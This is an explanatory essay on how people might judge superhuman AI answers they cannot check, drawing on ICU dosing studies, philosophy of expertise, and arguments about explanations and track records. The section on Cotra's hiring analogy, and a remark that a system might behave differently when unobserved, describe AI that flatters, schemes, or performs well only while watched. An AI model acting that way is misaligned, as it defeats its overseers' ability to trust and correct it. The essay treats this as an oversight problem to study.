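# Trusting superhuman systems whose explanations cannot be checked

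## The problem of judging a system that knows more than you do

Some AI systems now give answers that the people responsible for them could not have found and cannot fully follow. An overseer, which may be a person, a group or a weaker AI model, must still decide whether to accept those answers and act on them. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. Philosophers have studied an older version of the problem, in which a layperson must decide which expert to believe. The overseer could ask the system to explain itself and trust it only if the explanation is good, but judging the explanation may require the knowledge that the overseer lacks.

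### A dose that nobody can look up

Doctors in intensive care treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient. Researchers have built an AI system called the AI Clinician to recommend doses, and its advice could in principle be better than any doctor's. But *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* points out that this kind of treatment has no gold standard, meaning no agreed right answer against which to score a recommendation.

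*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how doctors respond to such advice. It put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a screen showing recommended doses. For each of six patients, the physicians chose doses, read the recommendation and chose again. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system, and in two of the six cases they set a dose dangerously high or low. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out.

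Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the unsafe doses were extreme and so probably easier to catch than real errors would be. A merely unusual dose is harder to judge, because it could be a mistake or an improvement on current practice, and a doctor's training gives no sure way to tell which. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies on such tools, found that clinicians often could not reliably distinguish correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

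The screen in the simulated ward also showed four explanations. One described how much better the recommended dose scored than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. The third listed the five pieces of patient data that counted most, and the fourth listed the three most influential training examples. A doctor cannot tell from any of these whether the dose is right. The mortality prediction comes from the same system, so a doctor who doubts the dose has as much reason to doubt the prediction. A doctor can confirm that the patient data match the chart and still not know whether they call for this dose.

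*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 of these doctors. The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, an average of 962 times compared with 704, but nearly all the extra looks were at the recommendation rather than the explanations. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a real difference. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they had looked at each one.

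Some superhuman answers are much easier to accept because people can test them without understanding them. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to design radio-frequency chips, the parts that send and receive signals in phones and car radar. The method starts from the performance the engineers want and works backwards to a circuit. According to Princeton University (2025), the layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes an article in which Sengupta compares one amplifier to a QR code. An engineer who has no idea why the layout works can still build the chip and measure its bandwidth and power use, whereas a hospital cannot give the same patient two different doses and compare the results.

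### Four questions inside "can I trust it?"

A doctor who asks whether to trust the recommended dose may be asking any of these:

1. Is the answer true? Is this dose better for this patient than what the doctor would have given?
2. Is the explanation correct? Are the stated facts right, and do they support the dose?
3. Is the explanation the system's real reason for the answer?
4. Will the system be right, and well-meaning, next time?

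A system can recommend the right dose of a drug but justify it badly, much as a student can reach the right sum by bad working. It can also give a correct justification that had nothing to do with how it arrived at the dose. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reports what produced the answer, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) stress in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a plausible explanation need not be faithful.

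If the system's justification for a patient's dose is sound, the dose is right, even if the system chose it some other way. But how the system chose the dose matters for later patients. Suppose it uses a shortcut, such as copying what doctors at one hospital usually prescribe, and supplies a textbook argument afterwards. The argument may be sound whenever the shortcut happens to give a good dose, yet be just as convincing when the shortcut gives a bad one.

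Being right and being well-meaning are also separate. Here, a system is well-meaning if it is working towards what the overseer wants, and not towards something else that has so far produced the same behaviour, whether or not it has feelings about anyone. A system could answer correctly whenever people could check its answers and behave differently once they could not.

### The explanation standard

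The explanation standard is the rule that people should trust a system more capable than they are only if it explains its answers better than human experts can. It has no canonical text. People who appeal to something like it have at least three requirements in mind, some more demanding than others.

Read literally, the rule requires the system to give better explanations than human experts do. This is appealing because a system that knows more about sepsis than any doctor ought to be able to explain more fully why a dose is right, answer more objections and identify where its own answer might fail. But someone has to judge whether its explanation is better than the experts', and the rule provides no method for a person without the expertise to do that.

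A different requirement is that the overseer must understand the explanation. The physicist Mario Krenn, of the University of Tübingen, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists cannot understand, and he calls this unacceptable, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). He argues that the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles, so his objection would stand even if every solution were correct. Clinicians, by contrast, tend to want understanding as a basis for trust. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey in which 79% agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems provide reliable and accurate insights. But understanding is weaker evidence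 than it feels like, because a person can follow every step of an argument whose premises are false.

The third requirement is that the overseer must be able to check the explanation, or at least enough of it. Zhang and colleagues defend a version they call verifiability without transparency, in which the user tests the claim and its supporting details without seeing how the system works inside. In their example, a conference organiser who receives a schedule from a language model can pick some of the speaker and room requirements at random and compare them with the records, without knowing how the model built the schedule. Checking an answer this way is separate from understanding how the system produced it, and neither requirement guarantees the other, so an overseer who insists on one may reject answers that satisfy the other.

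### Novices, experts and what each can judge

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) is the standard modern treatment of the layperson's side of the problem. Goldman defines an expert as someone who has an extensive fund of true beliefs in a field and the skills to apply them to new questions. A novice either has no opinions in the field or has too little confidence in them to use them in judging what experts say. A cardiologist and her patient are an obvious example, but the same person can be both expert and novice. The doctors in the simulated ward are experts on intensive care and can judge most of what a colleague tells them about it, but they are also novices on any question where a system knows more than every doctor.

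Goldman also divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the field of expertise, and the novice cannot assess their truth from personal knowledge. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to assess them. To a patient's family, "This patient needs less noradrenaline" is esoteric, while "She went home on Friday" is exoteric.

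The division depends on the novice's position and can change over time. Goldman gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone outside in Santa Fe on that day will be able to check by looking up.

Goldman notes in a footnote that a statement can be esoteric because the novice does not know the words, or because the novice understands it but still cannot tell whether it is true. This distinction matters for the explanation standard because clear writing by a system can remove only the first obstacle, but may leave a reader feeling that both are gone.

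Before Goldman, John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman thinks this too quick. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but may have other reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good. He lists five places to find them when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives
- the agreement of other experts
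- appraisals of the two by third parties, including formal credentials
- evidence of interests and biases
- track records, meaning the experts' past answers compared with what turned out to be true

The second and third items rely on the judgment of people who are already competent, so they are much less useful for assessing a system that is abler than every human expert. Other AI systems might take those people's place, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman uses probability to show why. If one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second would be more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's blind follower agrees in either case, so even a thousand such followers add no evidence. Two copies of the same AI model could be in much the same position, since whatever misleads one is likely to mislead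 the other.

Goldman's novice also has two rivals to compare, while a person using an AI system typically has one answer from one model.

### Telling the doctor from the pretender

The sceptical case goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*. Critias defines temperance, the virtue of self-control and good sense, as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of one's own knowledge and ignorance, and other people's. Socrates sees how valuable this would be, since a household or a city could give every task to someone who knew how to do it, and live without error. He then asks whether a person with only this knowledge could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

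He argues that only a doctor can test a doctor. Medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease, so anyone testing a doctor must ask whether what the doctor says about these is true and what the doctor does about them is right. Nobody could judge either without knowing medicine. Similarly, craftsmen can usually recognise others in their own craft.

The conclusion assumes that temperance is only a science of science, with no knowledge of any particular subject, and that testing a doctor means examining his words and acts. Plato's argument does not cover a layman who counts which doctor's patients recovered. But it applies directly to explanations, because an explanation consists of words about a subject, which someone must judge to be true or false.

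A further worry with advanced AI is that, unlike Plato's pretender, it may have all the knowledge it needs but use it for its own ends. Ajeya Cotra illustrates this with an analogy in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021). An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and make a parent's decisions, such as where the child will live and go to school. The child has no résumés or references to go by and must rely on whatever interview or work trial they can think up. Some applicants are Saints, who sincerely want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child in the short term or fits the letter of the instructions. The rest are Schemers, who want control of the company for their own purposes.

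The child could ask every applicant to explain their plans and hire the one whose explanation makes the most sense. This is more or less the explanation standard, and Cotra argues that it fails in two ways. A Sycophant may give an incorrect explanation that makes a terrible plan sound good to an eight-year-old, and then faithfully carry out that plan. A Schemer may correctly explain an excellent plan they have no intention of following, and drop it once hired.

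Other tests do no better. If the child hires an applicant who makes the decisions the child would make, the company gets an eight-year-old's decisions. If the child gives each applicant a trial period and picks the one with the best results, Sycophants and Schemers both have a strong incentive to perform well until the trial ends. In the analogy, the child represents the people who train a powerful model, and the hiring process represents training, which selects a model by its outward behaviour.

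Cotra says herself that the analogy is imperfect and only meant to convey intuitions. She reports that optimists find it too anthropomorphic, because they expect AI models to behave more like tools, or out of habit, than like applicants with plans. Many of them also expect that a model trained to answer honestly where people can check will probably stay honest where they cannot. The story is also stacked against the child in a way that real oversight is not. It removes credentials, outside opinions and any record from before the interview, which is most of what Goldman's novice has to work with, and an eight-year-old is a poor designer of tests. How much an adult overseer could do with better tests is the point on which people disagree, and they fall roughly into five camps:

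- Supporters of the explanation standard would trust only a system that explains its answers better than human experts can, partly because a party that meets every objection while its rivals cannot, which Goldman calls dialectical superiority, probably knows more than they do.
- Others would trust a system with a long record of answers that turned out to be right, whether or not it can explain them.
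- Researchers who draw on the theory of interactive proofs hold that a limited overseer can check a claim without understanding it, as long as each check has a known chance of exposing a false one.
- Advocates of debate would set a second AI system to argue against the first, so that the judge can rely on each side to point out the other's errors.
- Sceptics hold that outsiders cannot recognise some kinds of expertise at all, because telling good work from bad in those fields already takes the expertise.

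## The case for trusting only what explains itself better than we can

Suppose two systems recommend the same vasopressor dose for a patient with sepsis. The first shows only the dose. The second adds that the patient's blood pressure has stayed low despite several litres of fluid, that more fluid would probably collect in the lungs, and that a higher dose is therefore the safer way to raise the pressure. A doctor can do little with the bare number except accept or reject it. With the explanation, the doctor can also check how much fluid the patient has had, or object that this patient's heart would not tolerate the higher dose.

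Supporters of the explanation standard see three advantages in the second system. Its explanation exposes premises that someone can challenge. It also teaches the doctor something that may help with the next patient. Finally, a system that knew no medicine would have struggled to produce the explanation. An overseer who cannot judge the medicine has to rely mostly on the third advantage.

### What a bare answer leaves out

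In "The Theory of Everything", the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, the physicist David Deutsch imagines that an alien scientist gives humanity an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of any experiment but explains nothing. Engineers could describe a spaceship to the oracle and learn that it would explode on take-off, but not why or how to prevent it. They would also have to design the ship themselves before they could ask. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would save people the trouble of doing experiments, but they would need theories as much as ever.

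Part of this argument does not carry over to current AI. Deutsch's oracle only predicts, whereas the Princeton method for designing radio chips produces layouts that engineers can build and use without understanding them. Deutsch's example of weather forecasts is closer to the overseer's problem, because forecasts can be wrong. Forecasters explain their predictions partly so that people can judge how reliable the predictions are. Deutsch would take more precautions if tomorrow's wind depended on a distant hurricane than if it depended on a nearby area of high pressure, even if the forecast were the same.

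H.M. Cartwright makes a stronger claim in an essay for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Cartwright argues that if an AI system found new scientific laws but could not explain them, scientists could not independently verify them, and science would fill up with laws that nobody understood. Cartwright concludes that explanations are "therefore essential". The claim about verification goes too far, since scientists can test a law's predictions without knowing why it holds. But they cannot test everything. Deutsch gives the example of a theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. There are infinitely many such theories, and explanations help people decide which ones are worth testing.

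The second half of Cartwright's worry is about understanding for its own sake. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026) reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce beautiful new ideas, and he expects every mathematician to learn what it is like to be unable to keep up. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for explanations that convey understanding, as mathematicians traditionally have for proofs. These are good reasons to want explanations from a system, but not yet reasons to believe what it says.

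### Explanations that are hard to vary

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch compares science to working out a conjuring trick. Someone who has seen many magic shows can correctly predict that the woman the conjurer seems to saw in half will reappear unharmed, without knowing how the trick works. Deutsch calls this knowledge a rule of thumb, and it holds only in familiar circumstances. A spectator who has seen balls vanish from under cups cannot say whether the trick would also work with lighted candles without knowing how it is done. An overseer who relies on a system's record of correct predictions faces the same problem in a new kind of case.

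Not every explanation helps, though. In Greek myth, a magic seed compels Persephone, the goddess of spring, to visit the underworld every year, and winter comes because her mother Demeter, the goddess of agriculture, grieves while she is away and makes the world cold. In Norse myth, winter comes when the god Freyr is losing his war against the forces of cold and darkness. The two stories account for the seasons about equally well, and a storyteller could replace one set of gods with another without losing anything. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. No one could replace parts of this explanation so freely. It also requires the northern and southern hemispheres to have opposite seasons, which they do.

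Deutsch calls an explanation "hard to vary" when every detail in it has to be as it is. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, notes that Deutsch uses this idea to explain why scientific theories can predict things that nobody has ever observed. A supporter of the explanation standard can use it too, because anyone can make up a story whose details don't matter, but it is much harder to produce a hard-to-vary explanation without knowing the subject.

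Deutsch holds that there is no reliable way to justify an idea as true or even probable, and he expects even the best explanations to contain mistakes. In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) says that an explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to account for the facts, seems to conflict with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. He adds that an explanation that is good by these criteria may be less true than a bad one. He has also accepted explanation as a sign of intelligence, which is different from trustworthiness. In an exchange reported in SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked whether a model that worked out quantum gravity and could explain its thinking would count as having human-level general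 intelligence. Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

The tests are also hard for a novice to apply. On Deutsch's account, the quality of an explanation depends partly on how well it fits with everything else people know at the time, and a novice does not know most of it. Almost anyone can see that another god could replace Demeter, but a patient's relative who reads that fluid would collect in the lungs cannot tell whether the same words would have justified half the dose.

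The relative could still ask the system to argue for half the dose. If it produces an equally good explanation for that, the first explanation was easy to vary and gives little reason to prefer one dose to the other. This test needs no medical knowledge, but passing it shows little, because a system can seem to pass by refusing to argue for half the dose or by deliberately arguing badly.

### Models that need no separate explanation

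*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), objects to a common way of explaining models, although it is often cited in support of requiring explanations. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Researchers often explain a black box by building a second, simpler model that imitates its outputs. Rudin points out that the imitation cannot be perfect, because if it were, people would not need the original. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the user does not know when.

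Even an imitation that always gives the same answers as the original may give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using age and criminal record but not race. Because age and record are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could explain the same predictions by race, which the original never used. She also describes heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected an image classifier. For one photograph, the map for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute", so the maps gave no reason to choose one label over the other.

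Rudin wants people to use interpretable models instead, meaning models simple enough, or constrained enough in form, for people to see how they reach an answer. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, takes more than 130 factors. A machine-learning method called CORELS produced a complete alternative with three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

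- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

COMPAS and a three-rule model had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. A judge can see that the three rules ignore how serious the current crime is, and can allow for that. According to Rudin, COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS questionnaires will contain at least one error.

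She rejects the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing these improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm would have. She therefore suggests a rule against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

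This proposal is narrower than the explanation standard. Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data with meaningful features, such as age and prior offences, and she accepts that some fields might need a black box, although she had not come across one. Her rule also does not apply where the black box is better than any interpretable model, which is the case with a superhuman system. By "explanation" she means an account of how the model works, whereas a doctor asking why a dose is right wants to know about the patient.

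Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need*, defends a requirement that concerns the decision instead of the model. He first argues that an accurate system does not guarantee good decisions if people cannot tell when to rely on it. He cites an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those advised by a system that was right 86% of the time were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less than the 55.5% for those without advice. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer. In another study, by Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. They did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

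These results show that people misuse accurate advice, but not that explanations would fix this, and Buijsman admits that the explanations now available usually fall short. His second argument is that fairness requires giving people reasons for decisions about them so that they can contest those decisions. He concludes that a person should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI system, even if an opaque system helped them reach it. This requirement would protect a patient's right to an answer, but it would also prevent a doctor from using a dose whose justification went beyond what any doctor knew. Buijsman says his subject is whether people ought to use such systems. He makes no claim about whether they need explanations to be justified in believing an answer, a question that Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, describes as still hard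 to answer.

### Judging the speaker by the argument

Goldman gives the best argument that an explanation can help even someone who cannot judge its content. He lists five sources of evidence for a novice, and the explanation standard depends on the first, the experts' own arguments. He distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a belief.

In direct argumentative justification, a listener has good reason to believe a conclusion because they have good reason to believe the premises and to think the premises support it. An intensive-care doctor might accept a colleague's choice of dose this way. A novice seldom can, because it takes specialist knowledge to judge many of the premises and how strongly they support the conclusion.

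In indirect argumentative justification, the listener draws a conclusion about the person arguing. Goldman imagines a dispute between two experts in which the first rebuts whatever evidence the second offers, but the second never rebuts the first. A novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but can see that only the first expert keeps answering. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority, and says he does not mean greater skill at debating.

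The novice then makes two inferences:

1. From performance to expertise. The best explanation of why one side had an answer to everything is that it knows more about the question, or has better methods.
2. From expertise to truth. Someone who knows more is more likely to have reached the right conclusion.

If an AI system can answer every objection from the world's best intensive-care doctors, and they cannot answer its objections to their preferred dose, its recommendation probably reflects something they do not know. This inference is a real reply to Hardwig's view that a layperson's trust in experts must be blind. It is also the most plausible basis for trusting only AI systems that explain themselves better than we can.

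Goldman is cautious about how much a novice can rely on this. Quick, smooth replies may suggest that an expert has already considered the other side's points, but skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression without the knowledge. He cites a warning from Scott Brewer, who has written on how courts use scientific experts, that demeanor is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. Such a market existed in ancient Greece, where the sophists were paid to teach rhetoric, and exists today in legal systems where each side hires its own experts. AI companies have a similar incentive to make their models sound knowledgeable if users prefer, and pay for, models that do.

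A user who has only one system to consult can question it themselves, as a rival system would. Nick Chater and Simon Myers, writing for Warwick Business School, recommend questioning an AI system much as people question one another, by asking for its reasons, changing an assumption to see what happens to the answer, and comparing today's answers with yesterday's. A novice can often spot a contradiction without knowing which statement is true. But Chater and Myers concede that a capable enough system could pass all these checks and still be unreliable, or be trying to deceive the user.

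### When the system would win either way

Goldman's two experts are both human, so we can reasonably expect the one with the weaker case to have more trouble defending it. A superhuman system debating human experts may defend a wrong answer as easily as a right one, because its greater knowledge would help it do both. Winning would still show that it knew more than the experts, but would be much weaker evidence that its answer was right.

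This can happen even if the system is honest. It could be mistaken about one patient, and the doctors could miss the flaw in its argument because they lack the knowledge to find it. If the system has other aims, its expertise is no protection. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Researchers in both groups could presumably have claimed to be experts.

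How much a good explanation should raise an overseer's confidence depends on how often right and wrong answers come with one. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right before anyone hears the explanation. Let *a* be the chance that the system explains better than the human experts if its answer is right, and *b* the chance that it does so if its answer is wrong. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that the answer is right once the system has explained better is

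*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose 60 of 100 recommended doses are right, and the system gives the better explanation for 90% of the right doses and 30% of the wrong ones. That makes 54 right doses and 12 wrong ones, so a dose with the better explanation has a 54 in 66 chance of being right, or about 82%. If the system is so persuasive that it gives the better explanation for 85% of the wrong doses instead of 30%, the 54 right doses come with 34 wrong ones, and the chance falls to about 61%. The overseer then learns almost nothing from the better explanation, because 60% of all the doses were right to begin with.

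The explanations for the right doses are equally good in both cases. Improving them further would hardly help, because even if the system explained every right dose better than the experts could, the chance would still be only about 64%. The chance depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, as with Goldman's guru and his followers. That ratio is 3 in the first case and about 1.06 in the second.

A failure to explain also becomes less informative. In the first case, a dose without the better explanation has only an 18% chance of being right, so rejecting it makes sense. In the second case, it has a 50% chance.

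These percentages are only illustrations, and measuring *b* for any real system would require experiments on how persuasive explanations affect people. Deutsch would reject the calculation because he does not think science works by assigning probabilities to theories. But a doctor deciding whether to give a drug needs some view of how likely it is to help.

A defender of the standard can respond by replacing the human experts with a rival system of equal ability that argues for a different dose. If the rival can expose the flaws in a wrong answer, *b* might fall from 85% back to 30%, and the better explanation would again raise the chance to about 82%. Advocates of debate between AI systems rely on something like this. The rival must be able to find the flaws, and the judge must be able to recognise them.

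Another response is to ignore how impressive the explanation is and count only the parts that the overseer can check. An eloquent explanation cannot change how much fluid the patient's chart records. Suppose the system recommends 100 doses, 60 right and 40 wrong, and every right dose passes the checks while half of the wrong ones fail. Then 60 right doses and 20 wrong ones remain, so a dose that passes has a 75% chance of being right. But if the system can build a wrong recommendation entirely from true chart entries, with the mistake in a step that only a better doctor than the overseer could judge, nearly all the wrong doses will pass and the checks will do very little to separate them from the right ones.

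The standard would be more useful if the overseer relied either on a rival that can find the system's mistakes or on checks that wrong answers tend to fail. Either change would replace the comparison with human experts. A system could pass either test without explaining anything better than a human expert does, and it could fail both even if it explained everything better.

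## The case for trusting a proven record without an explanation

A hospital could judge a system that recommends doses by its patients' outcomes instead of the system's explanations. It could randomly assign some patients to doctors who follow the system and others to doctors who choose doses themselves. If survival is clearly higher in the first group, the hospital has good reason to use the system, even though it still cannot tell which individual doses were right, or why.

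This approach fits reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process.

### Checking an expert after the event

Goldman suggests that track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts. But a novice who cannot judge answers in the field seems unable to tell which past answers were right. Goldman replies that a statement only experts can assess at first may later become one that anyone can check. For example, a novice can check a predicted eclipse over Santa Fe by watching the sky there on the day. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions correctly, a novice can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, without learning what it is.

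A homeowner who can't fix an air conditioner can likewise tell whether it cools the room after a repair. An expert is often unlikely to succeed by luck, because many of these problems have a huge number of possible solutions. If only one of 10,000 medicines would cure a patient, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Guessing ten yes-or-no questions correctly is more likely, at about 1 in 1,000. The patient might also have recovered anyway, so the novice needs to know how often untreated patients recover.

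Goldman admits that novices can rarely find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. AI systems are easier to investigate, because a tester can run them on thousands of cases before anyone relies on them. Shen (2022) argues in *Trust in AI* that being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that understanding how it works is neither. Doctors already trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with new pacemakers check their pulse at first but gradually come to trust the device.

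### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The best examples for this view come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century and are still not sure why it helps.

Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on explanations that seemed good. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, an extensive operation for breast cancer, because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to prevent it. Those who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

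Supporters of track records conclude that when theories are this unreliable, insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate tool. The examples do show that a careful test can be better evidence than a plausible theory. But the people who designed these trials knew enough medicine to decide what to measure and which patients to compare, and an overseer may not know enough to make similar choices when testing a superhuman system's answers.

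### What a record leaves out

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which often have too many steps for anyone to check. They borrow an example from Goldman, who also developed reliabilism. If a reliable machine makes a good espresso today, it will probably make another tomorrow, but a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. Since one good cup tastes the same either way, the drinker needs other evidence about the machine. For simulations, Durán and Formanek name four sources:

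- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether differently built models give the same result
- the history of successes and failures with the techniques used
- expert knowledge, which helps people choose the assumptions and recognise an implausible result

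A track record is therefore only part of their case for trusting a simulation. They also want researchers to have reasons to think each of these methods is reliable, and they admit they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning and gives an example of an impressive score that justifies nothing. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang tested a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. Some showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure called AUC, which means that, given one random photo from each group, it would rate the one from the second group as more criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests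 that it had found some real difference between the two sets of photos.

Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of their face, however well a neural network sorts photos of faces. Developers can also raise a model's accuracy by choosing data and settings that suit it. A defender of track records could reply that the test was too narrow, because sorting one collection of photos is different from identifying criminals among strangers. That seems right, but recognizing it takes some knowledge of photographs and policing. In a field that nobody understands well, an overseer may not know which differences between the test and real use matter.

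### Replacing your own judgment

Even when a system has a good record, its overseer has to decide what to do when they disagree with it. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues, of authorities in general, that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons on the question, instead of adding to them. She calls this the pre-emption thesis. It applies when the person conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working out the answer themselves. Baril's *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book of that name, reports that even thermometers and GPS systems count as authorities in this sense.

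An invented example shows the appeal of trusting a proven record. Suppose a doctor and a system each answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The doctor gets 80 right and the system gets 94. They disagree on 20 patients, and the system is right on 17 of those. The doctor would get 94 right by always accepting the system's answer, but only 87 on average by compromising and accepting it in a random half of the disagreements.

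But overruling the system helps if the doctor can tell when it is wrong. A doctor who overrules it for four patients, three of whom it got wrong, will get 96 right. The argument for pre-emption is therefore strongest when the overseer cannot recognise the system's mistakes.

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, objects that pre-emption causes problems when a person already agrees with the authority, perhaps for the same reasons. A doctor who had chosen the right dose for good reasons would have to discard those reasons after learning that the system recommended the same dose.

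Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, considers whether AI systems should have this kind of authority. He accepts that some could qualify, but argues that three standard objections to pre-emption are stronger for AI:

- **Authorities can miss things.** A user who sees an AI system's excellent results may wrongly assume that it has already considered everything the user knows.
- **People can get stuck trusting a bad authority.** An AI system can influence what its users see and believe, and it may show none of the hesitation or incoherence that would give away an unreliable human.
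- **People give up their own reasons.** If the system returns only an answer, its users have no other reasons to put in their place.

Lange doesn't measure how often any of this happens. In the hotel-review experiment that Buijsman cites, people made the opposite mistake and usually kept their own answer when an accurate system disagreed. A language model's answer can also include doubts and reasons, though those reasons may not be what produced the answer.

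Lange prefers what he calls a total evidence view, on which the system's answer counts heavily but the user weighs it with everything else they know. The user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
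4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. In an ordinary case, Lange's user believes the same thing as Zagzebski's but keeps looking for signs of trouble. Lange hopes that this will also stop experts from losing their skills. The fourth condition is the hardest to apply to a superhuman system. A doctor who knows that a patient stopped taking a medicine yesterday can check whether the system had that fact, but may not be able to tell whether it already accounted for a more complicated objection. Lange thinks that few current systems would qualify for deference, although some narrow medical-imaging tools come close.

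### What 3,000 successes prove

Statistics can put a number on a good record. If a system fails in a fraction *f* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of handling 3,000 cases without a failure, and a system with a higher rate has a smaller chance. In this sense, a tester who sees no failures in 3,000 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* cases without a failure is 3/*n*. A single failure in the 3,000 cases would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

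The tester only needs to recognise failures, not understand the answers. But the cases must be independent. If the tester used 100 patients and reworded each one's notes 30 times, the system might fail on all 30 versions of a patient's notes or on none. The test could then provide little more evidence than 100 cases, which would only put the failure rate below about 3%.

The cases must also be representative of those the system will handle in use. Even then, the limit applies only to the failure rate averaged over all cases. If 1% of patients are pregnant, a representative sample of 3,000 will include about 30 of them. If the system fails on none of those 30, its failure rate for pregnant patients could still be almost 10%.

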